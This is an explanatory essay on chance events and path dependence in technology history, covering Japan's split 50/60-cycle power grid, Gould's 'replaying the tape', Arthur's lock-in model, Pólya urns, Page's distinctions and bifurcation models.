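# Chance Events and Lasting Divergence in the History of Technology and Machine Intelligence

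## What it means for a future to depend on an accident

In 1895, Tokyo's main electricity company installed German generators that produced alternating current at 50 cycles a second. Two years later, Osaka's main company installed American generators that ran at 60. Eastern Japan still uses 50 cycles and western Japan 60, and power can pass between them only through costly converter stations. Chenxiao Xia (2024) writes in *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression* that most scholars trace the split to those two purchases.

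Would Japan have a single grid today if one of the companies had gone to another supplier? More generally, can a small event that might easily have gone differently permanently determine which technology a society uses? Economists, historians and philosophers of biology have all worked on this question, and people now also ask whether the arrival and form of machine intelligence depend on accidents.

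An outcome is contingent if some earlier event could easily have gone differently and the outcome would then have been different. A branch point is a moment when markedly different futures are possible and a small or chance event settles which of them follows. Both definitions require that the event could have gone differently and that the difference would have mattered. These two claims are easy to confuse, and philosophers did much to distinguish them in debates about fossils.

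### Replaying the tape

The best-known image of contingency comes from *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's book about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed that preserves animals from more than 500 million years ago. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result. One of the Burgess animals, Pikaia, was the earliest chordate known when Gould wrote, a member of the group that includes all vertebrates. Many of its contemporaries left no descendants. Gould argued that if Pikaia had left none either, there might be no vertebrates and no people.

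Gould described the experiment in two ways that are not equivalent. Sometimes he reruns the tape from "an identical starting point", and elsewhere he changes a small detail at the start and watches the difference grow. John Beatty's *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) draws two senses of contingency from these descriptions. In the unpredictability sense, the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, because random mutations and their order can make identical populations evolve differently. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on which earlier state occurred, so starting from A leads to O, while starting from A′ leads to O′.

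Causal dependence on the past can sound like a truism, so Beatty contrasts it with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its resting place doesn't show where it started. In Gould's view, the outcomes of evolution do depend on their starting points. Whales and fish both lack legs because they live in water, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnant pelvises, which are relics much like Japan's converter stations.

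Beatty also combines the two senses, so that earlier states were necessary, or nearly necessary, for the outcome but did not guarantee it. For Japan, that would mean the country as it stood in 1894 could have ended up with one frequency or two, depending on what the companies bought.

### How much an outcome depends on its past

Yemima Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* (1997) proposed measuring how contingent an outcome is by how sensitive it is to initial conditions, with less sensitive outcomes counting as more necessary. Mykola Bakaiev's *The (Im)possible Ways of History* (2019) applies a later version of her definition to the Battle of Salamis, where the Greek fleet beat the Persians in 480 BC. The emergence of Western civilisation was close to necessary if it would have happened whoever won the battle, and highly contingent if a Persian victory would have led to something nobody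 would call Western civilisation.

The proposal's main attraction is that it separates contingency from chance. If a marble is dropped into a bowl at random, chance determines where it lands, but where it comes to rest is hardly contingent, because it rolls to the bottom from almost anywhere. Conversely, a great deal may depend on a purchase that a company made for excellent reasons.

Sensitivity to small changes can't be the only measure of whether a future depends on an accident, though. Brett Park (2023), in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, examines the mathematics of the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance can lead to a storm much later. In such chaotic systems, nearly identical starting states eventually spread out over the whole range of possible states. Slight changes anywhere can then make large differences almost everywhere else, yet events far apart in time become probabilistically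 independent, so learning that the butterfly flapped its wings does not change the odds of the storm. Similarly, with a well-shuffled pack of cards, a different first cut would have put a different card on top, but knowing the first cut doesn't help predict the top card. If all of history behaved this way, every event would be a branch point and there would be little sense in singling any out.

A probabilistic version works better. Eric Desjardins's account, which Marc Ereshefsky and Derek Turner summarise in *Historicity and explanation* (2019), requires several possible pasts and several possible outcomes, with the probability of the outcome depending on which past occurred. Suppose events ran from A to B1 to C1, C1 could happen only after B1, and each step had a probability of 0.5. At A, the probability of C1 was then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the first step had a probability of 0.2 instead,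 the probability of C1 would be 0.1. We can measure how much B1 mattered by comparing the probability of C1 after B1 with its probability if B2 had happened instead. Here these are 0.5 and zero, so C1 depended entirely on B1. If C1 had been just as likely after B2, it would have made no difference to the probability of C1 whether B1 or B2 followed A.

### Accidents and determinism

None of this requires a view on determinism, the doctrine that the state of the world at one moment fixes every later state. In *Nature and history*, Jeroen Bouterse (2016) pictures possible histories as lines on a chart. In a deterministic world no line forks, but lines that start close together may still drift far apart or converge. In an indeterministic world lines fork, and the branches may later rejoin. Whether the present was inevitable depends on how far the possible lines converge on it.

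If determinism is true, strictly speaking nothing could have gone otherwise, so a determinist has to explain what it means to say that something "could easily have gone otherwise". Bouterse's explanation is that historical descriptions are coarse, so many slightly different states of the world fit the same description. For example, in some of the states that fit the description "someone tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914", he lives. His survival was therefore historically possible. It was not historically possible for Julius Caesar to wear a watch, because what historians know about ancient Rome rules it out.

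Beatty has come to favour real indeterminism. In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, he objects that anyone who replays the tape from an altered start needs something like a miracle to make the alteration. Worse, in his view, the alteration obscures whether Pikaia survived by luck, which is what Gould wanted to know. Ereshefsky and Turner reply that this takes sides in a metaphysical dispute for no good reason. Even if physical causes fully determine each toss of a fair coin, the tosses are still random in the sense that heads has a probability of one half.

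For the history of technology their position seems safer, since we can explain how Japan's grid developed without knowing whether physics is deterministic. An accident can be a truly random event or a cause too small or remote to belong in the explanation at hand, as a salesman's charm would be in an account of national power systems.

Turner's reading of Gould relies on the same point. According to Turner, Gould was interested in chance at the level of whole species. Which species persist and which die out can resemble an unbiased lottery, even if every individual animal dies of some definite cause. Similarly, each company may choose its generators for sound reasons, and the frequency a country ends up with may still have nothing to do with its merits. It is less clear that the Cambrian extinctions really were a lottery. T. Y. William Wong points out in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial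 Objective Probability* that *Wonderful Life* contains no explicit justification for the assumption that survival was independent of fitness.

### Contingent and inevitable at once

Wong's main complaint is that several definitions of contingency, including causal dependence and sensitivity to initial conditions, let an outcome count as contingent and inevitable at the same time. For example, the evolution of wings may depend on a particular body plan, but that body plan may be one that always appears.

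Wong uses St Pancras station in London to illustrate how an outcome can be causally dependent on earlier steps and sensitive to initial conditions, yet still happen reliably. If every track to Paris runs through Lille, reaching Paris depends on passing through Lille. Trains from neighbouring platforms go to cities far apart, so a few steps in the wrong direction could put a passenger in the wrong country. But passengers for Paris nearly always get there, because the signs are clear and the trains work.

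Wong therefore distinguishes two quantities. Trajectory propensity is the probability that a system follows a particular sequence of states, or trajectory, and equals the product of the probabilities of those states. Counterfactual robustness is the extent to which an outcome would survive disturbances, for instance because other trajectories also lead to it. An outcome with little robustness can still be almost certain if the system hardly ever leaves the one trajectory that leads to it.

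The reverse case, in which an improbable trajectory leads to a likely outcome, matters more for stories about inventions. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the step before, the whole trajectory has only about a 35 per cent chance. A long series of narrow escapes can therefore show that a particular trajectory was improbable, but the outcome may still have been likely if other trajectories also led to it.

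Wong proposes treating contingency as a probability between zero and one, relative to a stated range of scenarios. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, a work on social science methods, has a comparable rule that an event is critical only if it was both contingent and causally important.

Japan's generators meet that test less clearly than the usual story suggests. Tokyo could presumably have bought American machines, since Osaka did two years later, but nobody knows how likely that was. Xia also objects that the usual story is static, because it leaves out what people later did about the split. A government committee recommended 50 cycles for the whole country in 1914, but the government dropped the plan in 1919. When an earthquake blacked out Tokyo in 1923, Nagoya and Osaka could not send their spare power, partly because of the difference in frequency. Specialists then priced conversion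 at 37 million yen for a national 50-cycle system or 24 million for 60, and the government could afford neither. It chose 50 cycles in 1942 and 60 in 1945, then gave priority to rebuilding.

Even the boundary between Japan's two frequencies moved over time. In 1922 some 73 per cent of the power in the north-east ran at 60 cycles, which the region later gave up. The purchases of the 1890s probably made a split likely, but it became permanent only after a run of later failures to end it, some of which might also have gone differently.

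### Which outcome, under which description

How contingent an outcome looks also depends on how specifically it is described. "Edison's lamp in 1879" specifies an inventor, a device and a year, and an illness in the wrong month could have prevented that outcome. "An electric light" covers any such lamp, made by anyone at any time, and may have been close to inevitable. A broad description covers every case that a narrower one within it covers, and usually more, so it is at least as probable. Ben-Menahem discussed the link between necessity and description in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), and Bakaiev likewise links an event's apparent inevitability to how specifically historians describe it.

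People can therefore make an outcome look inevitable by describing it loosely, or accidental by adding detail. Bouterse encounters the same problem in the dispute over whether science had to turn out as it did, where much depends on what counts as a "significantly different" science.

Before arguing about whether an outcome depended on an accident, it makes sense to settle how to describe the outcome, based on what is at stake. For a household that wants light in the evening, the frequency of the supply hardly matters. But the difference in frequency between eastern and western Japan mattered a lot in March 2011, when Tokyo went through ten days of rolling blackouts after the Great East Japan Earthquake while western Japan had capacity to spare.

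### Timing, route and destination

An accident may change when something happens, how it happens, or what the eventual outcome is. People often cite evidence that an accident changed the timing or the manner as if it showed that the outcome changed too.

Penicillin is a plausible case of an accident that mainly affected timing. In 1928 Alexander Fleming saw that a mould on a contaminated Petri dish was holding back the growth of bacteria. Danielle Gerberi (2024) judges in *Alexander Fleming* that he could easily have missed it. If he had, somebody else might have noticed the mould's effect later, so the most likely result would have been a delay, though its length is hard to estimate. Robert Gaynes (2017) notes in *The Discovery of Penicillin* that purification and first clinical use took more than another decade. A discovery in 1933 might therefore have delayed treatment by five years or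 by much less.

Fleming's dish matters even less if the outcome is described more broadly, as "a drug against bacteria". Salvarsan, the first antibacterial drug, did not depend on it, and neither did prontosil, a red dye that Gerhard Domagk showed in 1935 to work against streptococcal infections, as *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?* recounts. A delay is serious for anyone who falls ill during it, but it does not give medicine a different future.

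Germany and Japan reached similar levels of household electrification in different ways. By 1935, according to Xia, 89 per cent of Japanese households and 85 per cent of German ones had electricity, compared with 68 per cent in the United States and 44 per cent in Britain. Germany had a single frequency and mostly government-owned utilities, which quarrelled but coordinated their lines. Japan had two frequencies and private companies that competed for customers, sometimes building lines side by side.

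Japan's split grid frequency is a difference in outcome, and it has lasted for more than a century. The country is still connecting the two systems rather than unifying them. Mitsubishi Electric has an order for another converter station, due to enter service by the end of March 2028. Cost is a major reason the split persists. Unifying the frequency on Kyushu alone in the 1950s cost about 110 billion yen. Someone with enough money and determination could still end the split, so "permanent" here means very expensive to undo.

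### One history

To tell whether an accident changed when an outcome arrived, how it came about or what it was, we have to know what would have happened without the accident. History has run only once, and Gould regretted that nobody can replay the tape. Historians do have rules for reasoning about what might have happened instead. Julian Reiss, whose rules Bakaiev sets out, asks that an imagined change contradict as little as possible of what is known, that it be likely given the conditions at the time, and that its consequences follow from the historical context or from general knowledge of how people behave.

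A Japan with one frequency satisfies these rules fairly well. American machines were on the market. In Germany, the manufacturers AEG and Siemens had made 50 cycles standard by the 1900s, so an early common standard could evidently last. But Germany differed from Japan in who owned the utilities and how they dealt with one another, so the comparison makes a single Japanese grid believable but doesn't establish how likely it was.

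Researchers try to do better in several ways. Some build mathematical models and run them repeatedly from the same start. Others run laboratory experiments, such as those with cloned populations of bacteria, which Beatty regards as the next best thing to replaying the tape. Historians reconstruct how particular technologies won, and look for natural experiments, in which a chance event affected one place but not a similar one. Researchers can also compare inventors, or whole societies, that worked on the same problem without contact. For machine intelligence, they have a short history to examine and arguments about a future that nobody has observed.

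## Models of adoption: how early chance decides a market

The simplest mathematical model in which early chance has lasting effects is the Pólya urn, which George Pólya introduced partly to describe the spread of infectious disease. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the colour drawn more likely next time, much as each sale of one kind of computer might make the next buyer more likely to choose it.

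The share of red balls eventually settles at a value nobody can predict. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that when the process starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, so a final share between 90 and 91 per cent red is as likely as one between 50 and 51 per cent.

Early draws have the most influence. The first draw changes the share of red from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth can change it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the first ball is red, there is a 75 per cent chance that more than half the balls in the urn will eventually be red.

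Yet the order of the draws makes no difference once we know how many of each colour came up. The probability of drawing red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. For red, blue, red it is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Both sequences leave three red balls and two blue ones, so the odds on every later draw are the same. An early red makes more reds likely to follow, but it adds only one red ball to the urn, as a late red does.

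### When one colour takes everything

In a Pólya urn both colours survive, whereas in many markets one product drives out the rest. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, analysed urns in which the probability of adding a red ball depends on the share of red but need not equal it, as it does in a Pólya urn. For example, suppose someone draws three balls, returning each before drawing the next, and then adds one ball of the colour drawn more often. If the share of red is x, all three balls are red with probability x³ and exactly two are red with probability 3x²(1 − x), so the probability of adding a red ball is their sum, 3x² − 2x³.

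At a share of 50 per cent, this formula gives a 50 per cent chance of adding red, so an even split tends to stay even. But at 60 per cent the chance is 64.8 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is 35.2 per cent, so any lead tends to grow and the even split is unstable.

Hill and colleagues found that the share of red always converges to a point where it equals the probability of adding red. Broadly, it can settle at such a point if the curve of that probability against the share has a slope below 1 there, but never if the slope is above 1. Here the slope is 1.5 at an even split and zero at both ends, so one colour is certain to take over the urn, and early luck determines which. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) relies on a version of this theorem.

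Economists have used a similar urn to model market shares, with the chance of the next sale proportional to a power of a product's present share. If the power is exactly 1, this is the Pólya urn, and every final share is possible. With any higher power, one product ends up with the whole market. With any lower power, the shares even out, a result that Pemantle reports from a model of how neurons grow. The Pólya urn is therefore a doubtful explanation for any particular market share, since a slight change in the power would remove the effect. The finding that chance can decide which product takes the whole market is much less sensitive, because it holds for any power above 1.

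Chance can decide the market even when one product is better. Suppose the power is 2, and red is twice as likely as blue to make the next sale when their shares are equal. The tipping point for red's share then falls from a half to a third. Red will usually win, but if bad luck takes its share well below a third once the market is large, it will probably disappear.

### Arthur's two technologies

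Urn models leave out the people who make the choices. Arthur (1983) added them in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. The economist Alfred Marshall had noticed in 1890 that if several firms all benefit from growth, the market may go to whichever gets a good start, but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur addressed this by treating the growth of the market as a process subject to small random events. Economists were slow to accept this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years.

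In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People come to the market one at a time, when their old equipment wears out. They cannot wait, and they keep whatever they choose. Half are of type R and prefer A, and half are of type S and prefer B. Both technologies have increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more rewarding to choose as more people adopt it. For example, engineers may improve a technology as they gain experience with it, or a standard may be more useful when more people share it.

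The numbers below are an illustration. Each adopter compares the two payoffs and takes the higher one.

| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first everyone follows their own taste. A type S adopter gives up 2 by choosing A, and a lead of 20 for A exactly makes up for that. If indifferent adopters stick with their own taste, type S adopters switch only once A is 21 ahead. From then on both types choose A, its lead grows with every adoption, and nobody chooses B again. The same happens in reverse if B gets 21 ahead. This is lock-in, a condition that a market is very unlikely to leave, or that is very costly to leave.

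Until then, A's lead goes up by one when a type R arrives and down by one when a type S arrives. Since the two are equally likely, the lead is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses and stops when 21 ahead or 21 behind. By a standard result, lock-in takes an average of 21 × 21, or 441, adoptions. A lead of 21 after 441 adoptions means 231 adopters against 210, or about 52 per cent of the market against 48, so market shares would still look close even though the outcome was already settled.

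A small head start makes winning more likely but does not guarantee it. If A begins with 5 more adopters than B, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 26/42, or about 62 per cent. A head start of 10 raises it to about 74 per cent.

Lock-in also depends on the size of the network benefit. If each earlier adopter added only 0.01 to the payoff, lock-in would require a lead of 201 and take about 40,000 adoptions on average. Many markets would never have that many. Even with the original numbers, a market of 200 buyers would more often than not end without lock-in.

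The outcome is most sensitive to how evenly the two types of adopter are balanced. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for unequal numbers. If 51 per cent of adopters are type R, A wins about 70 per cent of the time. If 55 per cent are, A wins more than 98 per cent of the time. Arthur notes that the model behaves in qualitatively the same way when the types are unequal, and one technology does still take over. But a moderate majority makes it almost certain which one, even though adopters still arrive at random. Chance therefore has a large role in this model only when the two types are nearly equal in number.

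### What follows from increasing returns

Arthur drew four conclusions from the model. The outcome may be inefficient, because adopters may pass over a technology that would have given higher returns. It becomes inflexible, because after lock-in a small subsidy or tax no longer changes anyone's choice. It is unpredictable, because someone who knows everyone's tastes and payoffs can work out only the odds of each technology winning unless they also know the order in which people arrive. And it is non-ergodic, meaning that small events do not average out over time and can determine the final market shares.

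A market can settle on an inferior technology without any chance event. Suppose everyone has the same taste. Technology A gives each adopter a benefit of 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B gives 8 plus 0.2. The first person chooses A, and so does everybody else. The hundred-and-first adopter gets 20 from A, but would have got 28 from B if the first hundred had chosen it. Rerunning this history would always give the same result, so the victory of an inferior technology is not by itself evidence that chance decided the market.

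An accidental outcome need not be a bad one. Arthur imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A small event, perhaps a dog running into the road, could settle which side everyone uses, and either side would work equally well. A process is path dependent if its later outcomes depend on what happened earlier in it, and not only on present conditions. David concludes in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

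To see the inflexibility, suppose A's lead has reached 100, which is worth 10 to every adopter. Type S would then get 8 more from A than from B, and type R would get 12 more, so a subsidy for B has to exceed those amounts to win them over. Both amounts rise by 0.1 with each further sale of A.

With a subsidy of 9, type S would choose B again and type R would still choose A, so A's lead would resume its random walk. If the government kept paying, there would be about a one in four chance that A's lead would fall far enough for both types to choose B. Otherwise, A's lead would grow until both types chose A despite the subsidy. Arthur describes policies of this kind as balancing on a razor's edge, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one can drive out the technology that had been winning.

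Intervening early is much cheaper. Suppose a government wants B to win and pays each buyer of B just enough to persuade type R, until B is 21 ahead. This costs about 21 in total if A and B start with equal numbers, but about 726, or 35 times as much, if A starts 100 ahead. However, the government is also least likely to know at the start which technology to support. As Arthur notes, the eventual returns to a technology may be hard to estimate.

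The same random order of arrivals has a lasting effect on market shares only with increasing returns. If each earlier adoption instead lowered a technology's payoff by 0.1, as might happen with hydroelectric power when the best dam sites go first, adopters would turn away from whichever technology got too far ahead. The lead could never exceed 21 adoptions, and the shares would approach 50 per cent each. If earlier adoptions had no effect on payoffs, the lead could grow without limit, but too slowly to affect market shares much. After a million adoptions it would typically be around a thousand, or a tenth of one per cent of the market.

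Increasing returns do not guarantee lock-in. Arthur shows that both technologies can survive if the benefits of experience eventually run out. But people's expectations may speed up lock-in. If buyers care about what others will choose later, they may pick a technology simply because they expect it to win, which helps it win. The published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that even rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

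The accidents in this model do not have to be truly random. Arthur defines a small event as one that an observer of the market does not know about. An observer who knew exactly when each person's equipment would wear out could predict the winner.

### Processes that keep the effects of their past

The economic historian Paul David connected these models to the study of history. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) defines a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which remote events, including chance ones, can significantly influence the eventual outcome. He calls such processes non-ergodic because they do not automatically converge to a fixed distribution of outcomes.

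A Pólya urn is non-ergodic, because its early draws have a lasting effect. One urn may settle at producing red about 80 per cent of the time, while another that started out identical may settle at 20 per cent. Shuffling a pack of cards, by contrast, is ergodic, because enough shuffles erase the effect of the starting order.

David used an urn of this kind to explain the dominance of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. If this continues indefinitely and the returns never stop increasing, one layout will take the whole market. Early choices largely determine which layout that is, because there are few previous choices to outweigh them.

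### History can matter without changing the destination

Many social scientists concluded from this work that history matters wherever there are increasing returns. Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, thought they had conflated several claims. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes outcome dependence, where past events affect what happens next, from equilibrium dependence, where they affect the long-run pattern of outcomes.

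In an urn with the opposite rule from Pólya's, whoever draws a red ball adds a blue one, and whoever draws a blue ball adds a red one. Each draw changes the odds on the next, so the process has outcome dependence. But whichever colour gets ahead becomes less likely to be added, so the urn always approaches an even split. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, concludes that history can affect what happens at every moment without changing the long-run result.

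Page suggests that early events may have affected how the American West was settled more than whether it was settled. Where people moved in 1852 depended on where others had gone in the previous three years, and the discovery of gold in California changed the route and the timing. But people would probably have moved west eventually without the gold rush.

Page also uses the Ergodic Theorem to set out what lasting dependence on history requires. Suppose a system has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and a path, however unlikely, from any state to any other. Then it has only one long-run distribution of outcomes, which doesn't depend on its early history. History can have a permanent effect only if at least one of these conditions fails. In Arthur's model, for instance, once A is 21 ahead, the market can't return to a state in which people choose B.

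This is a demanding standard, because real technologies rarely become impossible to abandon. Yet the long run may be too far away to matter. Bernard Friedman's urn, which Pemantle discusses, is an extreme example. Suppose every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. That one ball is enough to bring the shares to 50 per cent in the end, whatever the early draws. But convergence is so slow that, once the urn is large, halving its distance from an even split requires multiplying the number of draws by more than 10¹⁵⁰. The effect of an early accident, though not permanent in theory, is therefore permanent for all practical purposes.

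### When the order of events matters

Page also distinguishes processes that depend only on which events have happened from those that also depend on their order. The Pólya urn depends only on the number of reds and blues, as the two sequences with a probability of 1/12 showed. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and reserves path dependence in the strict sense for cases where the order can matter.

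The order of draws affects later chances in an urn where the number of balls added doubles each time. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and gains one ball of the colour drawn after the first draw, two after the second, four after the third, and so on. After red, blue, red, it holds six red balls and three blue, so the next draw has a 67 per cent chance of being red. After red, red, blue, it holds four red and five blue, and the chance is 44 per cent, even though both sequences contain two reds and one blue.

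In Arthur's model, the next adopter looks only at how many people have chosen each technology, so the order of past adoptions doesn't affect that choice. But the order in which people arrive can decide the outcome. Take 21 people of type R, who initially prefer A, and 21 of type S, who initially prefer B. If all the type R people come first, they put A 21 ahead, and all 42 people choose A. If the type S people come first, all 42 choose B. If the types alternate, each technology gets 21 adopters. A historian who knew only how many people were of each type could not work out how many chose each technology.

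### Increasing returns and exclusion

Page's most surprising claim is that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to have a lasting effect. The Ergodic Theorem does not involve them, and Page constructs urn models to prove both halves.

Page uses an urn with four colours to show that early chance can have lasting effects without increasing returns. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Every draw makes the colour drawn slightly less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But red and maroon support each other, as do green and brown. Someone who could not tell red from maroon, or green from brown, would see an ordinary Pólya urn, in which any final share is possible. Technologies can support each other in the same way, as chargers and electric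 cars do.

To show that increasing returns are not sufficient, Page gives both colours increasing returns but makes brown's much stronger. The urn starts with one maroon and two brown balls. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share. Drawing brown adds many brown balls, and the number added doubles every round. In every run, someone eventually draws brown, and maroon's share then falls towards zero.

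Page also argues that people attribute the effects of constraints to increasing returns. In one example, five people can buy two keyboards, QWERTY and an invented rival, ZRJSOC, at $5 each. Person 1 values either keyboard at $2, person 2 at $4, and so on up to $10 for person 5. Each sale of a keyboard raises that keyboard's value to everyone by $2. A salesman calls on people at random, offering one keyboard or the other. Persons 3, 4 and 5 will buy whichever they are offered, which raises the keyboards' value enough for person 2 and then person 1 to buy, and eventually everyone owns both. Each keyboard becomes more valuable as it spreads, but the order of sales does not affect the final result.

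Now suppose that sales of a keyboard don't affect its own value but lower its rival's value by $2. If persons 5, 4 and 3 buy QWERTY first, nobody ever buys ZRJSOC. If person 5 buys QWERTY and person 4 then buys ZRJSOC, person 3 no longer wants either. Person 5 later buys a ZRJSOC as well, and sales stop at one QWERTY and two ZRJSOCs. This time the order of sales changes the final result, even without increasing returns.

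People with limited money, space or time often have to give up one thing to get another. Page regards this exclusion as the true cause of lock-in to QWERTY, and thinks increasing returns only strengthen it. Arthur's model includes exclusion because each person chooses one technology and keeps it. If people could adopt both technologies, A could gain adopters without B losing any.

Page's view seems to go too far as an account of Arthur's model, though. When returns are constant, adopters still have to choose one technology, yet the market does not lock in. In the model, lock-in depends on exclusion and increasing returns together. Page also accepts that exclusion does not always produce path dependence.

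The correction is still useful because it raises the question of whether people can have both options. A typist could learn two layouts, though few would bother, but a regional power grid cannot run at 50 and 60 cycles at once, which helps explain why Japan's early purchases had such lasting effects. Page finds a similar pattern in Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. During the Second World War, wage controls stopped firms from raising pay but let them offer benefits, so employers began to provide health cover. A health-care system then grew up around employers' plans, which made those plans more attractive and individual ones less so.

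### What a model can establish

These models prove that certain outcomes are possible. Before Arthur, economists could assume that a free market would choose the best technology. In an introduction to a reprint of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page credits Arthur with making that conclusion conditional. If sensible, well-informed people can lock themselves into the worse of two technologies in a model, then good sense and good information are not enough to rule this out in real markets.

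The models also give researchers four conditions to check in a real case. Lock-in by accident is more plausible when the contenders are closely matched, when the benefits of joining the larger group are big compared with differences in taste, when those benefits keep growing, and when people cannot easily have both.

How often real markets meet the models' conditions is a separate question. Arthur ended the 1983 paper by saying that its relevance to the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven". Similarly, David wrote that the keyboard story "does not establish how much of the world works this way". Page offered the urn models to clarify people's thinking and did not claim that they were realistic or testable.

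Watching a single market may reveal little about whether early luck or buyers' preferences decided its shares. The colours drawn from a Pólya urn follow exactly the same probabilities as tosses of a biased coin whose bias was chosen at random before the first toss. Suppose a computer maker ends up with 12 per cent of the market. Early luck could have produced that share, as in the urn, or 12 per cent of buyers could have preferred its machines all along. The sequence of sales would look the same in either case. Rerunning the market with the same buyers would distinguish the two explanations, because luck would produce a different share each time and fixed preferences would not.

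Arthur and Page apply the same ideas to the early car industry but reach different conclusions. Arthur suggests that petrol cars in North America gained a small, temporary advantage over steam between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have served as well or better if engineers had developed it properly. Page thinks petrol would probably win almost every time, even if history were rerun a million times. Most Americans lived in the countryside, where it was much easier to deliver fuel in a can than to supply electricity. Both accept that all the competing types of car had increasing returns, but they disagree about how closely matched the types were, which an urn model cannot settle.

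## Models of bifurcation: when a change cannot be undone

In Pólya's urn and Arthur's market, the rival outcomes exist from the start, but in other systems they appear only when conditions change. For example, two word processors with incompatible file formats can share a market while people print their documents. Once people start exchanging files, they benefit from using the same program as others, and either program may take over. This shift is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's possible resting states as conditions vary.

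One of the simplest equations with this behaviour is

dx/dt = rx − x³ + h + noise

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. For the word processors, x could measure the second program's lead over the first, with zero for an even split. The number r rises with the benefit of belonging to the majority, h is any advantage the second program has on its merits, and the noise is a series of small random disturbances. No real market follows this equation exactly.

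The model is easier to picture as a ball in a landscape whose height at x is x⁴/4 − rx²/2 − hx. The ball rolls downhill, faster where the slope is steeper. It has no momentum, so without kicks it stops at the bottom of a valley.

### One valley becomes two

If h is zero and r is negative, the landscape has a single valley at x = 0. The ball ends up there wherever it starts, like Beatty's marble in a bowl. When r rises above zero, the valley floor bulges up into a hill with a new valley on each side, at √r and −√r. The ball is now on top of the hill, and a tiny push to either side can determine which valley it ends up in.

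In *Beyond the Fokker-Planck equation*, Berglund and Gentz (2001) worked out what happens when r rises slowly through zero. With h at zero and moderate noise, the ball has almost exactly a 50 per cent chance of ending up in each valley, and its position before the fork makes practically no difference.

The ball may not leave the hilltop immediately. If r rises steadily from −1 and there is no noise, the ball stays near the top until r is about 1, because the old valley had brought it so close to the middle. Noise shortens the delay, but someone who could see only the ball would still tend to date the branch point too late.

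A slight tilt can outweigh the kicks if the change is slow. Let D be the strength of the kicks, defined so that they alone would give the ball's position a variance of 2D after one unit of time. If D is 0.000001, h is 0.0001 and r rises by 0.01 per unit of time, a standard approximation, which ignores the x³ term while x is small, gives the ball a 66 per cent chance of ending in the favoured valley. If r rises a hundred times more slowly, the chance is 91 per cent, because the tilt has longer to act while the kicks partly cancel out. Luck therefore has most influence when the alternatives are closely matched, as in Arthur's model, and the change is fast.

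### Why restoring the old conditions may not help

Once the valleys are well separated, moving the ball from one to the other takes a much larger tilt. Suppose r stays at 1 and the ball starts in the left-hand valley, at x = −1. Raising h tilts the landscape to the right. At h = 0.38 the ball has moved only to about −0.63, and it rolls back to −1 if h returns to zero. At about h = 0.385 the left-hand valley disappears and the ball rolls over to about 1.15. This tilt is almost 4,000 times the one that gave a 91 per cent chance at the fork.

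Returning h to zero now takes the ball only to x = 1. To return it to the left valley, h would have to fall below −0.385, tilting the landscape the other way. This is called hysteresis. When h = 0, the ball can be in either valley, depending on what h was before. Berglund and Gentz note that the same kind of equation describes magnets and the circulation of the Atlantic, where the flow of fresh water into the ocean corresponds to h.

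The outcome also depends on how long the push lasts. If h jumps to 0.40, just past the threshold, the ball creeps across the place where the valley used to be and needs about 17 units of time to reach x = 0. The ball goes back to −1 if h returns to zero after 10 units, but ends up at 1 if h returns to zero after 20. Similarly, a wartime shortage could be severe enough to push an industry onto a new technology, but end before the change became permanent.

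### Three ways out of a valley

In that example the ball moved because its valley disappeared. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this bifurcation-induced tipping and distinguishes it from two other kinds. In noise-induced tipping, the landscape stays the same and an unusual run of kicks carries the ball over the hill. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the ball to keep up, even though its valley never disappears.

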